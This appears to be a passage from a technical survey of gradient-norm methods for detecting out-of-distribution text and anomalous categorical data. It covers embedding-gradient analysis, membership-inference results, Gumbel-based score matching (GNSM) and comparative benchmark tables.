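In this model the norm always equals 2(1 − p(x₂ | x₁)). It therefore ranks texts exactly as the conditional likelihood of the second token does, and does not depend on the first token's probability. It also varies little among very improbable tokens. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001 give norms of 1.98 and 2.00, although their log-probabilities differ by 9.2.

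With a larger vocabulary, the norm can usefully differ from the likelihood. The gradient is the actual next token's row of W minus the average of all rows, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities. An improbable token has a small gradient if its row resembles those of the probable tokens, as a near-synonym's might. If B's row were (0.9, 0) and the probabilities stayed the same, the norm when B is the next token would be 0.09 instead of 1.8.

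In a deep network, the Jacobian Jₜᵢ of the outputs at position t with respect to eᵢ takes the place of W:

gᵢ = Σ_{t>i} Jₜᵢᵀ(yₜ − pₜ).

The norm depends on both the prediction errors and the network's sensitivity to the token. If the model predicts every token almost perfectly, the errors are close to zero and the norm is usually small. A phrase repeated for a whole page is easy to predict after the first few copies, so the page could have a smaller norm than an ordinary article. This would resemble the failure of likelihood on plain images.

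### Moving between tokens

The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, but no token corresponds to the changed vector. Even in the two-token model, the gradient can be a poor predictor of the effect of replacing one token with another. If B has the embedding (−1.10, 0), the model predicts B after B with probability 0.9. The table shows the effect of replacing the first token A with this B.

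| Text | Actual change in log p(x₂ \| x₁) | Change estimated from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AA becomes BA | −2.20 | −0.44 |
| AB becomes BB | +2.20 | +3.96 |

The gradient underestimates one change by a factor of five and overestimates the other by a factor of 1.8. In a large network the estimate could be worse. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens occupies only 50,000 points in a space of perhaps several thousand dimensions, and at any step ordinary training evaluates the network only at those points. As with pixel levels, two networks can give the same output for every real text and still have different slopes. The embeddings move during training, so the network is trained at many slightly different points, which probably prevents the most extreme slopes.

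*Soft-Di[M]O* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for using points near a real token. To train image generators that output discrete tokens, it replaces each output token with a soft embedding, the average of all token embeddings weighted by the predicted probabilities. This is a relaxation, one of three strategies for learning with discrete choices that *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) describes. The other two are surrogate gradients, such as straight-through estimators, and probabilistic estimation.

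If f is the function to evaluate, ẽ the soft embedding and e a randomly chosen token's embedding, Zhu and colleagues show that

|f(ẽ) − E[f(e)]| ≤ ½L‖Σ‖,

where Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities and L limits how quickly the gradient of f can change. The bound shrinks towards zero as one token takes nearly all the probability. But it limits the error in the function's value, and a detector uses the slope. It also doesn't show that the slope at one token predicts the effect of switching to another.

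### Scale, length and common tokens

Suppose the network begins with a linear layer A. Multiplying all embeddings by c and dividing A by c leaves every prediction unchanged, because (A/c)(ce) = Ae, but it divides the gradient norm by c. This common factor does not affect the AUROC within one model, but it means that a threshold set for one model cannot be carried over to another, even one that makes identical predictions.

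Replacing c with an invertible matrix can also change the ranking of texts, as other changes of coordinates can. If the network first scales every embedding to a fixed length, each token can have its own c without changing the predictions, but the gradient norm would then depend on arbitrary differences in the lengths of the stored vectors.

A more practical problem is that the norm grows with text length. When the model generates the text, its prediction errors at different positions are uncorrelated, so the average squared norm is the sum of the average contributions from each position. If every token influenced all later predictions equally, this sum would grow in proportion to the number of token pairs, T(T − 1)/2 for a text of T tokens. A 100-token text would then have 110 times the average squared norm of a ten-token text, or roughly ten times the norm. If each token influenced only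 the next few predictions, the 100-token text would have about three times the norm.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens can overcorrect for length. In the second case, the longer text's norm would then be about a third of the shorter text's. A detector could therefore separate short messages from articles by length alone.

Common tokens also strongly influence the total because they contribute many of its terms. A program or a table may have an unusual norm because of its punctuation, while one strange word in a long article may barely change the norm.

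### Possible repairs

A start marker, which many models already place before a text, fixes the problem with the first token. If the norm includes the gradient with respect to the marker's embedding, the first token's improbability affects that gradient. The last token's gradient remains zero, but that token's improbability already affects the gradients of earlier tokens.

A detector could correct for length and position by comparing each log ‖gᵢ‖ with its values at the same position in held-out in-distribution texts of equal length. It would flag both unusually small and unusually large norms. Dauncey and colleagues' layer-wise detector makes a similar comparison for parameter gradients on images. Separate reference values for common tokens would also reduce the effect of punctuation.

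Another option is to divide the norm by its typical value under the model's own predictions. In the two-token example, the expected squared norm is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36, so the typical norm is 0.6. Dividing by this gives 1/3 if A follows and 3 if B follows. For a longer text, the detector could estimate the typical norm by keeping the context fixed, drawing alternative targets from the model's predictions, and computing the gradient norm for each draw. Dividing by this estimate would cancel the common factor c and much of the effect of length.

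Min-K%++, a method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, normalises log-probabilities in a similar way. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes the method as taking each token's log-probability, subtracting the mean log-probability under the model's predictions at that position, and dividing by the standard deviation. In the two-token example this gives 1/3 for A and −3 for B, which have the same absolute values as the normalised gradient norms. The gradient can therefore add information to the Min-K%++ score only when the vocabulary has more than two tokens.

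A fourth repair would estimate the effect of replacing token xᵢ with another token v:

log p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) + (eᵥ − eᵢ)ᵀgᵢ.

The first two terms cover the target role exactly, and the model already computes them. The last term estimates the change in the context role and isn't affected by rescaling the embeddings. But this estimate has the errors shown in the table above, and a detector would need a way to combine the estimates for thousands of possible replacements. None of the four repairs appears to have been tested in an embedding-gradient detector for OOD text.

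### The nearest test: membership in the training data

There also appears to be no published experiment that uses the norm of a language model's embedding gradient to distinguish in-distribution from OOD text. The closest test concerns membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data.

The reasoning is similar to that behind approximate mass. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) argues that if the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is large, the model would be more confident about some nearby input. A large gradient may therefore indicate that the model did not train on the original input.

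*Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. For each model, the paper compared 2,000 training texts with 2,000 held-out texts from the same collection, and predicted that texts with small gradients came from the training set. The Euclidean norm of the embedding gradient did not work, and only the gradient's largest absolute entry did, with AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.654 for seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The AUROC did not rise steadily with size, and the second-largest model had the lowest value.

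In a separate comparison on the one-billion-parameter model, the largest entry reached 0.667, while the ordinary loss reached 0.534. But at a threshold that misclassified 1% of held-out texts as training texts, the gradient method found only 0.05% of the training texts, fewer than the 1% expected from random guessing.

Wang and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on labelled examples to distinguish training text from held-out text. The AUROC was 0.680 with three norms of the embedding gradient as inputs, 0.763 with the norms of each layer's parameter gradient, and 0.786 with both. The embedding gradient therefore added a little information to the parameter gradients.

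These results don't carry over to OOD detection, because the held-out texts come from the same distribution as the training texts. An ideal OOD detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 on this test. Any higher value means the held-out texts look more unusual than the training texts, which could cause false alarms. Users should therefore calibrate an embedding-gradient detector on held-out text, not on the training set.

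### Other gradients that researchers use on text

Several recent methods have similar names or ingredients but measure something else. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) differentiates a classifier's output for its predicted class with respect to each token's embedding, and uses the gradient's norm to find trigger words that an attacker has planted. GradNormIR, from *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025), detects OOD documents, but it uses the gradient norm of a contrastive loss, which trains a search system to place related texts close together.

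*Trust The Typical* (2026) adapts image detectors to text by representing each text as a single vector of 1,024 numbers. It trains a logistic regression to separate in-distribution texts from synthetic ones and uses the regression's weights to compute "pseudo-gradients". The gradient of a logistic regression's output before the final sigmoid, with respect to the text's vector, is the weight vector. This is the same for every text, so its norm alone could not distinguish out-of-distribution texts from in-distribution ones.

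Other work looks for hallucinations, fluent but false answers. *Grad Detect* (2026) uses parameter gradients from each layer and reports an improvement of 3 to 8 percentage points over methods based on the model's confidence. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a question but take the gradient with respect to the weights of the last transformer block. Their detection score is

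‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′)),

where g and g′ are the gradients without and with noise. For trivia questions with Llama-3-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.723 for the best method based on hidden states. A model can give a false answer to a perfectly ordinary question, so this is not evidence about OOD text.

The noise experiment is relevant to the use of points between embeddings. Liew and colleagues varied the noise's standard deviation from 0.001 to 1 and describe the results as stable to within 2%. Yet for Llama-2 on one reading-comprehension dataset, the AUROC was 0.785 at 0.001, 0.692 at 0.1 and 0.798 at 1. If noise of 1 is large compared with the embeddings, the result at that level can't reflect the slope near the original tokens.

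### What an embedding gradient would have to beat

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, tested one ingredient of the embedding gradient, the network's sensitivity. Their method, BLOOD, estimates the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian between two neighbouring layers and doesn't use the prediction errors yₜ − pₜ. They fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, as classifiers on eight datasets and used sentences from a large, varied corpus as OOD data. The average AUROCs over the eight datasets were:

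| Detector | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.785 | 0.803 |
| Gradient norm at the penultimate layer | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| Energy of the classifier's outputs | 0.834 | 0.820 |
| BLOOD, last pair of layers | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.925 | 0.900 |

The gradient norm in this table comes from the classification loss and provides almost no information beyond the class probability. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's hidden representation is from those of the training texts, allowing for their spread in each direction. It was usually the best method, but unlike the others it needs the training data.

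That advantage disappeared when the OOD texts served the same purpose as the training data. With film reviews as in-distribution data and Yelp reviews as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.594 with RoBERTa and 0.393 with ELECTRA, while BLOOD scored 0.627 and 0.594 respectively. Sensitivity may therefore provide information that distance does not, which is a modest reason to test embedding gradients on this kind of shift.

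*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors for models that generate text. The model was trained to summarise BBC articles, and the OOD data came from four other sources of text. Perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) and entropy are calculated from the generated summary. The other detectors in this table use the hidden vectors of the input text.

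| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Samsum (chats) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 | 0.638 |
| Entropy | 0.598 | 0.769 | 0.934 | 0.871 | 0.793 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.884 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.916 |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

Perplexity ranked the CNN and Daily Mail articles in the wrong order, so likelihood can fail on text as well as on images. The embedding gradient depends on many of the same prediction errors, so it might fail in the same way.

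The Mahalanobis detector averages the hidden vectors of all the tokens, which can hide unusual ones. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with familiar texts whose two tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts whose tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average near zero, but AP-OOD separates them by learning which tokens to give more weight. A single norm for a whole text also discards the differences between tokens, though simple alternatives may not help. *Rainproof* (2022) averages detection scores over the tokens of a generated text, and reports no interesting results from using the minimum, maximum or standard deviation instead.

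A fair evaluation should also include a likelihood ratio. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) points out that this is the best possible test when the in-distribution and OOD densities are both known.

Mathematical problems would be another useful case, because answers to very different questions often consist of the same few digits and symbols. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how the hidden vectors change from layer to layer. Using Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL, it reports better detection than with perplexity or embedding distance.

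### Masked and diffusion language models

A masked language model predicts hidden tokens from visible ones on both sides. Masked diffusion models extend this to generating whole texts. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that these models are trained to predict the hidden tokens after each token is hidden with a random probability t.

For a given mask, the model uses visible tokens only as context and predicts only the hidden ones. The gradient at a visible token's embedding therefore still leaves out that token's own improbability. But the model replaces each hidden token with a mask marker, which also has an embedding, and the gradient at that embedding does depend on how improbable the hidden token is, even if that token is the last in the text.

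A detector could average the norms over many random masks so that every token serves in both roles. The result would depend on the share of hidden tokens, as image detectors depend on the noise level, and each mask would need its own backpropagation pass. No OOD test of this kind is widely known, but the literature on these models is recent and one may exist. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* studies a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but the task is again recognising training texts.

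## Experiments on categorical data

A categorical feature, such as a person's occupation, takes one of a fixed set of values with no natural order. Published tests of the gradient norm as an anomaly detector exist for tables of such features, but not for text. The main one is *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching*, by Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, who also developed MSMA. Their method, GNSM, replaces MSMA's Gaussian noise with a random relaxation designed for categories.

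### Turning a category into a continuous vector

A one-hot vector represents a feature with K possible categories by a 1 in the position of the actual category and a 0 everywhere else. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation turns this vector into K positive numbers that add up to one. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) both introduced it, under different names. Despite the second name, it is unrelated to the concrete score. In GNSM it works as follows:

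1. Add a small constant δ to every entry of the one-hot vector, which gives a vector α with no zeros.
2. For each category k, draw Gumbel noise G_k = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1, and compute (log α_k + G_k)/λ.
3. Apply the softmax function to the K results, and keep the logarithms of its outputs as the relaxed vector x.

The temperature λ is the noise level. As λ approaches zero, the softmax outputs become one-hot, and as λ grows they become equal. For K = 2 and δ = 0.001, with the same Gumbel noise for both categories, the outputs are (0.97, 0.03) at λ = 2 and (0.59, 0.41) at λ = 20.

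The density of the relaxed vector has a known formula, and entry j of the gradient of its logarithm is

−λ + λK · softmax(log α − λx)ⱼ.

Suppose K = 2, λ = 2 and the softmax values in this formula are 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient's entries are then −2 + 4 × 0.9 = 1.6 and −2 + 4 × 0.1 = −1.6, so the log-density rises if the first category's value increases and the second's decreases. The entries always sum to zero because the softmax values sum to one.

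### Training and detection

Denoising score matching works with any noise whose log-density has a known gradient. GNSM therefore trains a network to predict the gradient above from x and λ alone, without seeing the original category. The network outputs a vector ε_θ, which gives the estimate −λ + λK · softmax(ε_θ). When the target is subtracted from this estimate, the −λ terms cancel, so the loss for one feature is

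λ²K² E‖softmax(ε_θ(x, λ)) − softmax(ε)‖², where ε = log α − λx.

The full loss sums this over all categorical features and over 20 temperatures spaced geometrically from 2 to 20. Mahmood and colleagues found that training converged faster when they replaced the squared distance between the two softmax vectors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both losses have the same ideal solution, the average of softmax(ε) over all the records that could have produced x.

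As in MSMA, the detector computes the squared gradient norm of a new record at each of the 20 noise levels. It then computes the density of these 20 values under a mixture of three to nine Gaussians fitted to the norms of normal records, and flags the new record as an anomaly if the density is low. If the table also has numerical columns, their part of the gradient comes from ordinary Gaussian denoising.

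Features with more categories have more influence on the norm. The average squared length of a feature's training target is λ²K(K − 1)/(K + 1), which is 0.67λ² for two categories and 48λ² for fifty.

### Rare values and unseen values

The exact gradient hardly depends on how rare a category is, although Mahmood and colleagues expected GNSM to identify records made up of rare categories. Suppose a feature has ten possible values and every training record has the value A. With δ = 0.001 and λ = 2, the exact gradient has a norm of 2.1 at A and 18.8 at any other value B, so B would be easy to flag. But if one training record in a million has the value B, the norm at B drops to 2.1, the same as at A.

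This is the stray-mode problem again. Records with the value A almost never produce a relaxed vector like that of B, so how rare B is has almost no effect on the gradient near B's vectors.

A high temperature cannot solve this problem by merging separate peaks, as strong Gaussian noise can. Dividing by λ shrinks log α and the Gumbel noise by the same factor, so a network given λ can undo the division. At λ = 20 the relaxed vector looks almost uniform, but the original category still nearly always has the largest entry.

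A trained network only approximates the exact gradient, so its norms may still depend on rarity. The network also has to extrapolate, because it is trained on noisy inputs but, in GNSM's formulas, the detector applies it to the original record without noise. At λ = 2, the log-odds between the true category and another are about half as large in the noisy inputs as in the original record, and at λ = 20 they are about a twentieth as large. The original record is therefore more extreme than almost all the training inputs.

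### The tabular benchmark

Mahmood and colleagues tested GNSM on seven public datasets of about 1,000 to 300,000 records each. All are purely categorical except Census, which also has five numerical columns. Probe and U2R share the same normal network traffic but contain different kinds of intrusion. For each dataset, they trained on 80% of the normal records, validated on 10%, and tested on the remaining 10% and all the anomalies.

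Two of the four rival methods are simple. Isolation Forest counts how many random splits it takes to separate a record from the others, and ECOD measures how far each feature's value lies in the tail of that feature's distribution. The other two use neural networks. DAGMM fits a mixture of Gaussians to an autoencoder's features, and Deep SVDD learns features that place the normal records inside a small sphere.

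The table gives average precision in percent, with standard deviations over five runs. Average precision summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged records that are anomalies. A random ranking would score about the share of anomalies in the test set, which is given in the second column.

| Dataset | Anomalies in test set | Isolation Forest | ECOD | DAGMM | Deep SVDD | GNSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
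| Census | 40 | 40.6 ± 2.1 | 41.0 ± 0.2 | 32.9 ± 5.0 | 41.2 ± 3.4 | 47.8 ± 2.3 |
| Probe | 41 | 93.0 ± 2.3 | 95.4 ± 0.4 | 66.4 ± 9.4 | 89.2 ± 8.4 | 97.5 ± 0.6 |
| U2R | 4 | 52.7 ± 12.9 | 67.8 ± 1.4 | 10.1 ± 6.5 | 71.2 ± 24.7 | 82.4 ± 5.5 |
| Bank | 56 | 63.2 ± 1.7 | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 57.6 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 6.9 | 65.6 ± 3.5 |
| CMC | 17 | 22.7 ± 1.6 | 23.8 ± 1.8 | 25.0 ± 5.8 | 22.0 ± 6.2 | 25.9 ± 9.9 |
| Solar | 30 | 68.0 ± 3.5 | 72.2 ± 0.9 | 50.8 ± 5.2 | 51.2 ± 3.9 | 63.3 ± 5.4 |
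| Chess | 1 | 2.3 ± 1.4 | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 0.7 |

GNSM beat the next best method by 6.61 points on Census, 2.09 on Probe and 11.18 on U2R. On Bank and CMC, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Both simple methods beat GNSM on Solar, which has only about 800 training records. Every method did badly on Chess, which has just 27 anomalies.

Several of these results are close to chance. On Census, GNSM scores 47.8, while a random ranking would score about 40. The other methods score barely above chance or below it. On Bank, the best result is only 11 points above chance.

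Mahmood and colleagues point out that GNSM has the best average over all seven datasets, at 54.9 compared with 52.6 for ECOD, the runner-up. Nearly all of that lead comes from U2R. Without it, the averages are 50.3 and 50.1. ECOD needs no training and doesn't account for how features combine, so a method that learns the whole joint distribution should arguably beat it by more.

The benchmark also does not show how much the Gumbel relaxation contributes. None of the competing methods adds Gaussian noise to one-hot vectors and measures the gradient norm, as MSMA would, and none ranks records by a learned likelihood.

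### Finding bad segmentations

Mahmood and colleagues also applied GNSM to image segmentation, in which a model assigns each pixel a class such as "dog" or "background". They trained a GNSM network on photographs paired with correct segmentations from the Pascal VOC dataset. The network takes both as input but estimates the gradient only with respect to the segmentation, so it can learn which segmentations suit which photographs.

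They then ran DeepLabV3, an existing segmentation model, on 1,449 other photographs and used GNSM to rank its outputs by how anomalous they were. For the 50 most anomalous, they measured how the detection score correlated with the true quality of the segmentation. They measured quality with the Dice coefficient, which is higher when the predicted and correct regions overlap more, and with two distances between the edges of those regions, which are larger for worse segmentations.

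GNSM's detection score had a strong negative correlation with the Dice coefficient and strong positive correlations with both distances, as it should. On the same 1,449 outputs, Deep SVDD's score correlated only weakly with the Dice coefficient, and its correlations with both distances had the wrong sign.

A correlation within the top 50 shows that, among the outputs a detector ranks as most suspicious, higher detection scores go with worse segmentations. It doesn't show whether these 50 are worse than the other 1,399, or how many failures the detector missed. If all 50 were complete failures, the correlation could be near zero because their quality would hardly vary. The two correlations also come from different sets of images, since each detector has its own top 50.

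The example images give more direct evidence. Most of GNSM's top-ranked segmentations were complete failures, with nearly everything labelled as background, or had large parts of the object missing. Deep SVDD's were mostly reasonable. A stronger test would use all 1,449 outputs to measure how well each detector separates good segmentations from bad ones. It would also include DeepLabV3's own confidence as a baseline, since the model already computes it with every prediction.

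### Cost and the number of categories

GNSM is slow to train for tables of this size. Most of the networks trained for a million steps, which takes up to a day on one graphics processor, while the simple methods need only seconds. Mahmood and colleagues saw performance improve as the networks became deeper and wider, so their settings may not be the best.

Temperatures below 2 caused numerical problems, so the experiments leave out the range in which relaxed vectors come closest to real categories. At λ = 1, the original record's log-odds would be comparable to those of its noisy versions, and the network would not have to extrapolate as far.

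The method also needs to know every possible category in advance. This ruled out some benchmark datasets whose categories had already been converted into separate yes/no columns. A category that wasn't known in advance has no position in the one-hot vector, even though a new category may be the clearest sign of an anomaly.

The features in the seven benchmark tables have few categories. The tables have 25 to 396 one-hot columns, and *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Liang and Xie, 2026) lists 6 to 33 original features for them, so each table averages between 3 and 12 categories per feature. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one-hot encoding a text of 1,000 tokens would produce 50 million numbers at each noise level. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether GNSM would work on text.

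### Gaussian noise on tables

Later work suggests that the detector may not need so many noise levels. Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026), in *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, measured the norm of a learned gradient on 57 tables, treating every column as continuous and adding Gaussian noise. With the same kind of network, a single noise level had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.584, compared with 0.550 for MSMA's multiple levels.

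Their own method, K-DSM, reached 0.627, the best of the 14 methods in the comparison. It gives each column j its own noise level,

σⱼ = 0.5 × (1 + 0.33(κⱼ − 3)),

limited to between 0.1 and 2. Here κⱼ is the column's kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has heavy tails. For a yes/no column, the noise level is 0.17 if both values are equally common, but it reaches the upper limit of 2 if one value has a share of 1%.

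Those results come from training on normal records only. When the training data also contained unlabelled anomalies, K-DSM's average fell to 0.188, lower than all but one of the classical methods compared. Livernoche and colleagues explain that training pushes the gradient towards zero at every training record, including the anomalies. The ten-category example shows the same weakness, since a single B in a million records was enough to make B look normal.

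To reduce this problem, they keep a slowly updated copy of the network and, in each batch, skip the 20% of records with the largest norms under that copy. This raised K-DSM's average to 0.343, slightly above the best classical method's 0.321.

### Using probabilities instead of gradients

Zhang, Liang and Xie's detector, MaskDiff-AD, hides some of a record's values at random and uses a masked diffusion model to predict them from the rest. The score is the average negative log-probability of the hidden values over many random masks and nine masking rates from 10% to 90%. The method uses neither relaxation nor gradients.

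This is closely related to the concrete score. If the model hides only feature j, the negative log-probability of its true value equals

log(K + Σ c),

where the sum runs over the concrete-score entries for changing feature j to each of its other K − 1 values. Unlike the gradient of the relaxed vector, this quantity does respond to rarity. In the ten-category example, a value with a share of one in a million has a negative log-probability of 13.8, while that of the common value is practically zero.

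MaskDiff-AD had the best average rank of 14 methods on 14 tables, including the seven that Mahmood and colleagues used. The comparison did not include GNSM, and the test sets kept the original share of anomalies, which lowers average precision. ECOD appears in both studies, however, and offers an indirect comparison:

| Dataset | GNSM | ECOD in the same study | MaskDiff-AD | ECOD in the same study |
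|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2R | 82.4 | 67.8 | 46.4 | 33.8 |
| Census | 47.8 | 41.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Bank | 65.6 | 66.5 | 23.9 | 19.2 |
| Solar | 63.3 | 72.2 | 20.3 | 21.9 |

MaskDiff-AD and GNSM both beat ECOD on U2R and Census. MaskDiff-AD also beat it on Bank, where GNSM did not, and roughly matched it on Solar, where GNSM clearly lost. These results slightly favour MaskDiff-AD, though the sizes of the gaps are not comparable because the test sets differ. MaskDiff-AD also takes much less compute, training in 32 seconds on a table of 268,000 insurance claims.

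MaskDiff-AD works directly with categories, but this was not always better. On U2R, its average precision was 46.4, compared with 71.4 for a detector that adds Gaussian noise to one-hot vectors and estimates how noisy a record looks.

MaskDiff-AD can also handle a large vocabulary, because it only has to predict a probability for each hidden token. Zhang, Liang and Xie trained it from scratch on text split into tokens by GPT-2's tokeniser. Its AUROC was 0.976 for spam emails and 0.957 for spam text messages, the best results in the comparison. The best detectors based on OpenAI's text embeddings did better on news articles (0.923, against 0.760 for MaskDiff-AD) and Yelp reviews (0.945, against 0.588).

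Energy-based models also provide probability ratios for mixed tables, because the energy difference between two neighbouring records gives their probability ratio. *Energy-Based Modelling for Discrete and Mixed Data via Heat Equations* (2024) trains these models without input gradients, by comparing the energy of real records with that of randomly altered ones. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* uses a version that adds Gaussian noise to numerical values and either keeps each category or changes it to a random one. It tests the models as classifiers and generators. No published anomaly detector appears to use the norm of the concrete score.
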